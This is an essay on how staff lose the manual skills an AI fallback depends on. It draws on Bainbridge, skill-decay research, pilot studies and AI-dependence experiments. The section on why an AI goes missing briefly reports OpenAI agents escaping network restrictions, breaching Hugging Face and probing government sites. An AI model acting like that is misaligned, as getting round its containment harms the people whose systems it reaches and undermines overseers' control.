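# Losing the manual skills that a fallback from AI depends on

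## What a fallback is and what it asks of people

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) for judgements that trained staff used to make, such as which alarm matters most, which case carries the greatest risk, or whether a design will hold. These organisations need a plan for when the AI is unavailable, when people no longer trust it, or when someone switches it off. The usual plan is to return to simpler tools and human skill, and this simpler way of working is called a fallback. But people keep a skill by using it, and they have little need to when the AI works well. A fallback can therefore weaken for years while every routine measure of performance improves.

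In this invented example, two operators run a chemical plant's night shift from a control room. Instruments measure temperature, pressure and flow throughout the plant. Operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run a physical process, keeps those values near their targets, and an alarm sounds when one of them leaves its permitted range. An AI system reads and sorts the alarms. One night a cooling-water pump slows down. Everything it cools gets warmer, pressures rise, and sixty alarms go off within four minutes. The AI groups them into one incident at the top of the screen, with the pump as the likely cause, a risk score of 0.8 and a suggestion to start the standby pump. An operator reads this, agrees, and starts it.

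The operator has acted on an AI-driven judgement, which is an assessment, ranking or diagnosis that an AI system produces and people act on. Manual skill is the ability to do the same task without the AI, using ordinary instruments, records and reasoning. Despite the name, most of the work is mental. Starting a pump takes one click, and the hard part is seeing that sixty alarms have a single cause. People in control rooms and online services call this work triage, which means deciding what an alert or failure is, how serious it is, and what to do first. A risk score is a number that a model produces to rank cases by how likely or how bad a harm is.

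### What disappears and what stays

Suppose the pump slows on a night when the AI is off. The operators still have working instruments, alarms and written procedures. They have lost only the AI that used these to decide what to do.

| What the AI supplied | What remains | What the operators must now supply |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of alarms | A list of alarms in order of arrival | Which alarm to look at first, and which ones are only consequences of another |
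| A summary with a likely cause | Instrument readings and charts of recent values | A picture of what the plant is doing, and a check that the instruments themselves are right |
| A suggested action | Written procedures | The choice of procedure, and the recognition that none of them fits |
| A risk score | Alarm limits and automatic shutdown | An estimate of how bad this could get and how much time is left |

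People still need manual skills in a plant with automatic shutdown, although the shutdown can make losing those skills look harmless. It responds only to measured conditions. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, valves close and the plant goes to a safe state, whatever anyone in the control room believes. This limits the damage, but it does not keep the plant running, and it does nothing until the limit is reached. Somebody has to make judgments during the minutes or hours between the first alarm and the shutdown limit, which is when the AI used to do much of its work.

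A simpler system can therefore demand more skill than a complicated one. The fallback gives operators the same instruments and binder that their predecessors used before the AI arrived, but those predecessors worked from bare alarm lists every week, and today's operators lack that practice. If engineers have added alarms over the years, assuming the AI would filter them, the bare list is also longer than any the earlier operators had to read.

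### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns process plants much like this one. It describes how designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They don't choose these tasks because people do them well, and they may give little thought to supporting the people who do them.

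Once a process is automated, its operators mainly have to monitor the automation and take over when it isn't working. Taking over is harder because something has already gone wrong by then, so the process probably needs unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator at that moment should be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average, but automation tends to leave operators less skilled and with more to do.

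An experienced operator controlling a process by hand can move it to a new level with few actions, and the output settles smoothly at its target. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the finer points of timing and of how far to turn a control, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. An operator who is unsure at the controls cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own last correction, and he has to counteract his own errors in addition to his other work.

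Mental skills suffer in a similar way. How readily people retrieve knowledge from memory depends on how often they use it. People also learn how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether their ideas worked, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need a running picture of what the plant is doing now and what it will do next, which training can't give them in advance. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has to take over at once starts without it. On the night of the slowing pump, even someone who knows the plant thoroughly would need time before they could make much use of that knowledge.

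Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of automated plants had a temporary advantage, because the people monitoring them were former manual operators who relied on skills from their earlier work. Their successors would not have those skills. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Non-acquisition means never learning the skill, because the AI did the work from which a person would have learnt it. A refresher course may be enough to restore a decayed skill, but not to teach someone who never learnt it. The next section covers how fast skills decay.

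Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to watch for the cases the procedures miss and improvise. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point, arguing that the field tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of its own remedies, including procedures and automation, would work without that variation.

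Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it, but they get almost none when the automation rarely needs them. A training budget is also hardest to defend for a system that rarely needs its operators.

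*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper that reasons from earlier studies of process operators and of attention. It reports no experiment in which someone took automation away and measured the result. Its argument applies fully only to failures slow enough for people to deal with, in processes too costly or too dangerous to simply stop. Bainbridge's example of such a process is an aircraft in flight, and a great many industrial and online systems meet both conditions. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, no operator can help, so the designers must provide a reliable automatic response or not build the process.

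The control computers of 1983 mostly held variables steady, and people did most of the fault diagnosis. An AI that sorts alarms and names causes takes over part of that diagnosis, so operators lose practice in the skill the plant kept them for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the irony to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It adds that people who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never develop the skills to judge the result. It is a position paper, and it describes the evidence that the irony carries over to agents as still emerging.

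In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, describes an example from online services. A company was running two versions of the same service, one written in the programming language Java and one in Go. The Go version mishandled a rare case and caused an incident. The responders did not know Go, and the engineer who wrote the service had long since left, so they asked an AI to translate the relevant Java code into Go. They had trouble reviewing the AI's code, and after they deployed it, it caused another incident. Reed estimates that this made the incident two to three times as long as it would otherwise have been, but concedes that nobody can prove such a figure. This is a single, second-hand account, but it illustrates Bainbridge's point about monitoring rather well. The responders were supposed to check work that they had given to the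 AI because they could not do it themselves.

### Why an AI goes missing

The simplest reason for a fallback is an outage. A server fails or a network link breaks, the AI's screen goes blank, and everyone knows at once that the fallback has begun.

Compromise is less clear-cut, because an AI that an intruder may have tampered with can keep producing rankings that look normal but that nobody should rely on. The staff of an online service also want the AI most during an attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said after its July 2026 breach that its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the intrusion, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. If the intruders had reached that AI as well, the investigators would have had to work without it during the attack.

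Operators may have reason to distrust an AI even if no intruder has tampered with it. For example, its rankings may stop agreeing with the instruments, and somebody has to notice and decide to switch it off. This takes manual skill before the fallback starts, because an operator who cannot read the plant has no grounds for overruling the AI. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for a related reason: gradual failure is hard to spot. An AI's failure can also be hard to spot if it still produces fluent summaries while getting the cause of a problem wrong.

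The remaining reasons are decisions made elsewhere to withdraw software that still works. A supplier may end a contract, or a developer may stop running its own models because it considers them unsafe. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, provided examples of both in 2026.

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during a training exercise and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and tool use means letting it operate other software. The pause had no set end date and was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further by attacking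 it. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The word "internal" suggests that OpenAI's own researchers lost access to the models, not its customers.

The incident behind the pause also involved a small fallback. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's automated safety switch did not go off, and staff had to shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

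This was OpenAI's second such halt in three months. OpenAI wrote in August that immediately after its own agents breached Hugging Face, it paused running its frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some training paused for two weeks and that the largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

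The supplier's decision concerned Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from OpenAI and others. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down the contract, and it proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Developers had eleven weeks' warning, the longest notice the contract provided for, and Cursor was to receive no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

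OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November it extended the access without naming a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* recounts, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then the tool was called Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement includes OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models. The developers therefore kept every OpenAI model they already had and, if OpenAI held to its notice, went without the new ones for about fourteen weeks.

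None of these cases involved a control room losing its alarm sorting, and none tested a fallback of that kind. But they suggest that withdrawal is not a purely technical matter. A plant that rents its AI can lose it even when nothing is broken, and the end date may depend on somebody else's investigation. The Cursor affair shows that a threatened withdrawal also may not happen. A manager who had spent those eleven weeks retraining staff would have found the expense hard to justify in December.

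### A more reliable AI, a less reliable whole

A short calculation shows why the reliability of the AI, taken alone, can mislead. A year has 8,760 hours. Let *u* be the share of the year in which the AI is missing, and *f* the share of those hours in which the fallback also fails, meaning that people cannot do the job adequately without the AI. The hours in which nobody and nothing does the job properly are then

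uncovered hours = 8,760 × *u* × *f*

The values of *u* and *f* in the table are invented.

| | AI missing | Hours missing per year | Fallback fails | Uncovered hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI, practised staff | 1% | 87.6 | 5% | 4.4 |
| Newer AI, break-even point | 0.2% | 17.5 | 25% | 4.4 |
| Newer AI, unpractised staff | 0.2% | 17.5 | 40% | 7.0 |

The newer AI is unavailable for only a fifth as long as the older one, which offsets a rise in the fallback's failure rate from 5% to at most 25%. At 40%, the fallback fails eight times as often, and the plant has more uncovered hours than it had with the less reliable AI. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect the fallback to get worse as the AI becomes more reliable, since people also got practice during the 87.6 hours without the older AI.

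The sum leaves out whatever the AI does better than people during the rest of the year, which may matter far more than a few uncovered hours, so it does not show that reliable AI is a bad choice. The fallback also stops mattering on this measure if the AI is reliable enough. An AI that is unavailable for less than 0.05% of the year, about 4.4 hours, leaves fewer uncovered hours than the older arrangement even if the staff can do nothing without it.

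That last reassurance depends on *u* being as small as people think, and an estimate based on past outages leaves out supplier decisions and safety pauses. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, which is 264 hours, or 3% of a year. If the plant lost its AI for that long, practised staff with a 5% failure rate would leave about 13 hours uncovered, while staff with a 40% failure rate would leave about 106.

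The formula also treats every hour as equally dangerous, but a cyberattack can disable the AI and disrupt the plant in the same hour. An average over quiet nights would then understate the risk.

Downtime is easier to measure than *f* because it appears in ordinary records. The value of *f* depends on what researchers call return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task just after the automation is taken away. An organisation can observe this only when the AI is actually unavailable or during an AI-off drill, in which staff work without the AI and someone measures how they do. A plant that hasn't measured this performance can report that its AI is unavailable for 17.5 hours a year without knowing whether its *f* is 5% or 40%.

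## How skill fades when AI does the work

People can fail at a job without the AI for four reasons, each with its own remedy. Two of them are skill decay, in which an operator has lost the ability, and non-acquisition, in which the operator never learnt it.

An operator can also keep her general skill while her knowledge of the particular plant goes out of date. Suppose engineers reroute a cooling line and replace two pumps. When she worked by hand, she had to learn about such changes to do her job, but now the AI accounts for them and she may never hear about them. She could still trace sixty alarms to a single cause if the plant were the same as it was five years ago. An up-to-date drawing and a walk around the site would help her more than practice.

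Operators also lose practice at checking. Those who could judge an alarm for themselves stop doing so because the AI is usually right. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) summarises its effects: people verify less and adopt the system's errors. Checking less can be a reasonable use of time when errors are rare, but it lets more wrong answers through. It may also remove the only practice left to an operator who has handed over everything else.

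### A model of practice and forgetting

Let *S* be an operator's skill just before she handles a case by hand, where 0 means no ability and 1 means full skill. Handling the case closes a fraction *a* of the gap to full skill, which raises *S* to *S* + *a*(1 − *S*). Skill then decays at a rate *b* per month until the next manual case, *T* months later, which multiplies it by exp(−*bT*). If cases keep coming at the same interval, *S* settles where the gain from each case just makes up for the loss before the next one:

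*S* = *a*·exp(−*bT*) / (1 − (1 − *a*)·exp(−*bT*))

The values in the table are invented. Each case closes a fifth of the gap (*a* = 0.2), and the plant has four cases a month. At *b* = 0.05 an unused skill halves in about 14 months, and at *b* = 0.01 it halves in almost six years.

| Share of cases the AI takes | Time between manual cases | Skill if *b* = 0.05 | Skill if *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
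| None | about a week | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.5 months | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 25 months | 0.07 | 0.41 |

With the faster decay, skill falls by about a third when the AI takes 90% of the cases. Raising that share to 99% makes the wait between manual cases another ten times longer, and most of the remaining skill is lost.

Skill fades over months. If a practised operator handles one case in ten manually, her skill falls to 0.77 after five months and 0.66 after a year. If she handles one in a hundred, her next manual case comes after 25 months, when her skill is down to 0.27.

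The model's most serious omission is that the cases left to people are harder. An AI tends to take the common cases and leave people the ones it cannot classify. A skill of 0.60 might be enough for an average alarm but much too low for these. The model also uses the same *a* for every person and every case, although a hard case may teach an expert a great deal and a beginner almost nothing, particularly if nobody later learns the right answer.

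The model also doesn't account for past skill. It predicts that a former expert and a complete newcomer who get the same cases will end up at the same level, although the expert may need only a refresher. It also leaves out the effect of watching the AI closely, which may keep some skills alive.

### What happens to unused skills

The standard source on skill decay is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis, or study that pools the results of earlier ones. Arthur and colleagues collected 189 data points from 53 articles and kept 178 after removing outliers. In a typical study, researchers tested a group right after training and again after a period without practice. The measure of loss, *d*, is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within the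 group. A *d* of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation.

| Time without practice | Data points | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Later authors often repeat the figures in the article's abstract, where the loss grows from almost nothing to −1.4 after more than a year. But the detailed results give −1.27 for the longest interval, based on three data points, and the loss goes up and down across the shorter intervals. Different studies tested different tasks after different intervals, so the results mix the effect of time with the effect of the task. Half the data come from breaks of a week or less. Only 21 of the 178 points concern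 breaks longer than three months, which are the most relevant to an organisation with a reliable AI.

It is also hard to estimate *b* from these numbers. The article describes −1.4 as performance at less than 92% of the earlier level, but *d* does not measure the share of a skill that remains. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.4 means that the average person now scores below about 92% of the group as it was just after training. The practical drop could be small or large, depending on how much people differed to begin with.

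Performance fell more on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and accuracy fell more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32). These figures, which pool breaks of all lengths, suggest that triage and diagnosis are among the more fragile skills. However, 88% of the data came from laboratories, and a newly trained volunteer is quite unlike an operator with twenty years in a control room. Arthur and colleagues also excluded any study in which people rehearsed the task mentally during the break, whereas an operator who watches an AI sort alarms all night can still do so.

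Other reviews disagree about which skills fade faster. Arthur and colleagues found that skill at continuous tasks, such as tracking or problem solving, faded faster than skill at fixed sequences with a clear end, such as preflight checks. They had expected the opposite. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis, found that skill at fixed sequences faded faster. Both reviews found that longer breaks and heavier mental demands go with greater loss. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review, draws 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. It criticises earlier reviews for relying on few studies, most of them with short breaks.

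### Pilots who kept flying

Airline pilots are a closer match for an operator using an AI, because they keep working while automation does much of the task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours.

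The 16 pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, though only two of them said they even sometimes practised with everything off. The researchers turned off the autopilot, and in some runs also the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which control movement to make. During the arrival, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude once in 48 assignments with full automation and five times in 48 in each hand-flown condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worse in the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

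The pilots did worse on the mental side of flying. The researchers removed the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this but no longer practised it. Fifteen could tune in the beacon, but seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

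Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the fault warnings. When the pilots' own altimeter began to lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. With a false airspeed reading, 15 pilots followed the instrument until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings in refresher training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

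The experiment cannot show whether the pilots missed cross-checks out of a habit of not checking, as it appears, or because their ability to diagnose problems was fading. The pilots also missed more speeds and altitudes with the autopilot off, and the researchers suspected that some did not fully understand how the autothrottle, which controls engine power, behaves without the autopilot.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that following the automation closely may preserve the skill. That is plausible, and if true, the simple model above overestimates how much skill attentive people lose. But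 the correlation comes from 16 pilots in one session, and those who found navigation difficult may have differed in other ways.

The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with a group who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how quickly they lost skill. It does show that the pilots were better at controlling the aircraft by hand than at navigating. This fits an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots stopped flying altogether for four months. They kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

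### How much the automation does

How much work the automation takes over matters, as well as how long people go without practice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments on what they call the degree of automation. The degree is higher if the automation acts at a later stage of the task or does more within a stage. An AI that starts the standby pump has a higher degree of automation than one that only groups the alarms.

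The meta-analysis compared routine performance, performance when the automation fails, and workload. As summarized in Johnson (2025), a paper on industrial automation, it found that a higher degree of automation can improve routine work and reduce workload but worsens people's awareness of the situation and their recovery from failures, which is the pattern that worried Bainbridge.

Poor recovery isn't necessarily evidence of forgetting, however. Someone may recover badly because she has lost track of what is happening, even if she could do the task well with ten minutes to catch up. Practice would not fix that, although a better display might. It is also unclear how far such experiments apply to real plants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies in a reply to the researcher Kaber, have reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex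 system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results cannot be scaled up to them.

### The 2026 models of AI dependence

Several authors have tried to turn this evidence into a mathematical forecast. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a population's capability *H*, from 0 to 1, and the share of work *D* that it delegates to AI:

rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

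In one equation, people learn only from work they still do themselves, and they forget at a rate β. In another, they delegate more when the AI's capability *K* exceeds their own, and more still when others delegate. The authors conclude that human capability collapses abruptly once *K* passes about 0.85.

The factor *H* + ε makes learning proportional to the skill people already have, apart from a small constant ε of 0.01, so people who have lost nearly everything relearn extremely slowly. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The simple model above assumes the opposite, that people learn fastest when they have most to learn. In that model, an operator whose skill has fallen to 0.07 returns to 0.89 within three months of getting her four cases a month back. Neither recovery time was measured, but an organisation planning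 its fallback would still want to know which assumption is closer to the truth, because that determines whether retraining is routine or hopeless.

The forgetting rates look more solid because they come from published studies, but Park and colleagues calculate each one from a single observed decline and the time over which it happened, using β = −ln(1 − decline) / time. The rates cover students with an AI tutor, doctors performing colonoscopies, drivers with satellite navigation, and pilots. Fitting one unknown to one observation always gives a perfect fit, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method has "zero degrees of freedom". The formula also assumes that people delegate everything and learn nothing, so it cannot test the learning half of the equation.

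The pilots' rate is the easiest to check. The paper says their skill declined by 38% over about 240 months. It cites an article by Casner and Schooler, but the figure matches a different one, by Casner and colleagues, in which six of 16 pilots flew the wrong heading. Those pilots had no earlier test result to compare with, and a 38% failure rate on one task does not mean that pilots have lost 38% of their capability. The rate also depends heavily on which task is used. The paper's β is 0.002 a month. The same formula gives 0.0003 for the single pilot who couldn't tune the beacon and 0.012, about forty times as much, for the 15 who made at least one navigation error. The paper offers its value as an example of how slowly motor skills decay, but flying the right heading from a chart was one of the mental tasks.

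None of these observations shows a threshold, since each is a single point that a curve without a threshold could also pass through. The 0.85 threshold comes from a simulation of 100 artificial agents over 200 time steps, in which average capability falls from 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 to 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Without the simulation's random variation, the equations have a stable state of full capability for every *K* below 1. Changing the constants moves the threshold within a range of about 0.82 to 0.92.

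Park and colleagues test the capability equation on more data, using 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international school assessment. The fit is close (*R*² = 0.946). But they measure delegation by internet adoption, so the test does not involve *K* or the equation for how people choose to delegate, and a good fit cannot confirm a threshold in *K*. They say that the data do not establish a cause and that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

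Their advice on practice also needs careful reading. They report that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability. That puts capability at 0.305 instead of 0.159, still well below the 0.5 they treat as resilient. The simple model, whose constants are also invented, gives 0.76 for the same share of practice.

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, also finds a tipping point, using a different model. In it, people become much more tempted to use a tool once their own competence falls below 0.5, and using the tool lowers their competence further. Someone who starts with no skill becomes dependent when the tool is available more than about 38% of the time, while a well-trained person becomes dependent only above about 87%. Once competence has collapsed, it returns only if availability falls back to about 38%. Failing to learn a skill in the first place is therefore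 serious in this model, because two people with the same tool can end up competent or dependent depending on what they learnt first. Krakauer also distinguishes tools whose workings a user can reconstruct, such as maps, from those whose workings are hidden, such as satellite navigation.

Krakauer chose the constants behind these thresholds by hand. One of them, set to 12, controls how sharply the temptation rises around 0.5. If it is lowered to 6 and nothing else changes, the equations have only one steady state for each level of availability. Competence still falls steeply as the tool becomes more available, but there is no tipping point, and a person's history no longer affects their competence in the long run.

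Krakauer also fits half-lives of 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones to the results of Arthur and colleagues, whose article separates the two kinds of task only with breaks of all lengths pooled. It therefore contains no forgetting curve for either kind, and the fit is a poor match for the curve it does contain. With a half-life of 48 days, only about a tenth of the eventual loss would occur within a week, yet the average loss in the article was already −1.01 for breaks of one to seven days, compared with −1.27 for breaks of more than a year.

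The paper describes a vicious circle in which pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the automation, citing Casner and colleagues and an older review. This may well happen, but Casner's study didn't measure confidence or preference. Krakauer considers the evidence strong that earlier learning sets the threshold, but says no study has measured the model's quantities together in one system.

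He does propose an experiment that could reveal a tipping point. Researchers would make a tool more and more available to the same people, then less and less, and see whether their unaided skill returns at the same level of availability where it disappeared. They would have to test that skill repeatedly, and could use Di Santi and Florida's measure, which is the change in performance between two AI-off tests divided by the time between them. Di Santi and Florida's paper can't be used to estimate this rate in real people, because they simulated people and set their rate of skill loss in advance.

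## Experiments that take the AI away

To find out whether using an AI has harmed people's skills, researchers have to test them without it and compare them with similar people who never had it, or with their own results from before they started using it. People's work usually gets worse when they lose access to the AI, but that alone is no evidence that they have lost a skill, because the AI was doing part of the work.

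*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes two studies of people who worked with AI and then without it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people wrote better Facebook posts and performance reviews with AI, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next task, which they did alone. Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants without technical training for data science work. They compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost the extra ability when they lost the AI. As Shen and Tamkin describe them, the people in these studies failed to keep a gain. An organisation planning a fallback has more reason to fear that its staff will end up worse at the work than if they had never used AI.

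Even when people do perform worse after the AI is taken away, there are at least four possible explanations. They may have lost a skill, or never learnt it. They may be able to do the task but less willing to make the effort. Or the switch itself may disrupt their work, for instance if a familiar screen disappears halfway through a job.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | People do worse than in their own earlier tests, even when they try hard and have had time to settle in |
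| Skill never gained | People couldn't do the task before either, but others who learnt it without AI now can |
| Lost motivation | People give up or rush, and do better when the result matters to them |
| Disruption from the switch | The problem fades within the first few cases, without retraining |

Testing people before they start using the AI can distinguish a skill they lost from one they never had. Randomly assigning people to use the AI guards against its users having been weaker to begin with. Testing people again some days after their first test without the AI would show whether poor initial performance was temporary.

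### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

In the first trial, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems. Some of them had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%. The control group, which never had the AI, solved 74% and skipped 11%.

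Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and almost anyone could solve three with the AI's help. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the AI. The control group had therefore lost many of its weakest members before the test.

The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and using those results to decide whom to exclude. The exclusion rates were similar, at 12% with the AI and 13% without. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test, as the AI did. This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, so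 the faulty exclusion rule may have produced much of the first result. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The third trial replaced fractions with reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. After one easy question, the AI group answered five with the AI while the control group answered five without it, and then both groups answered three without it. The AI group got 76% of the last three right and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more, 8% against 1%, where any answer that took less than five seconds counted as a skip. The final sample was only 168 people, but the result makes it less likely that the effect is limited to fractions.

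Missed practice is a better explanation than lost skill, which is unlikely because people don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. By the time of the test, people in the second control group had worked through 11 problems by themselves and had seen the correct solution whenever they got one wrong.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on motivation. Because they told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, they treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. This seems too strong, since people also skip problems they can't do. In the second trial, extra skipping accounts for only about half of the six-point gap, and the rest comes from wrong answers by people who tried. The participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, whereas an operator with a failing pump has much better reasons to keep going.

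The trials do least to rule out disruption as the cause of the gap. The control group's sidebar controls for the change on the screen, but losing three solutions you have already seen is less disruptive than losing an assistant that answers everything. The test also had only three problems, all given immediately, and a longer one might have shown the gap closing by the tenth problem.

The second trial also asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

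| Use of the AI | People | Test problems solved | Change from the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

The loss seems to be concentrated in people who asked for answers, but they chose to do that, so this comparison isn't randomised. The bottom two rows show that people who ignored the AI beat the control group by 12 points, even though they had no more help. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, in a way that three easy problems didn't reveal. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less keen.

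A rough calculation suggests that this sorting isn't the whole explanation. If the AI made no difference to the people who used it for hints or not at all, all of the randomised gap of six points must come from the 61% who asked for answers. The effect on them would then be about ten points, close to the 12 points that separate them from the control group in the table. But hints may also have helped or harmed people, and the trial doesn't show whether they did.

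Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to the AI's speed, so that working alone feels slower and harder than it used to. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. These trials didn't test either idea directly. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

They also summarise two trials with students. Bastani and colleagues found that secondary school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, although a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. Barcaui found a lasting loss among undergraduates after coursework with AI. The students in both trials were still learning the material.

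### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers who use AI learn less from their work. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could use written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

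The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, although its reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). The AI saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance. But everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

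The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code) and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is more tentative than the overall result, but it fits the screen recordings. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into one. The errors in the group without AI were also more often about Trio itself, and programmers had to understand the library to fix them. The AI group got working code sooner but missed this practice.

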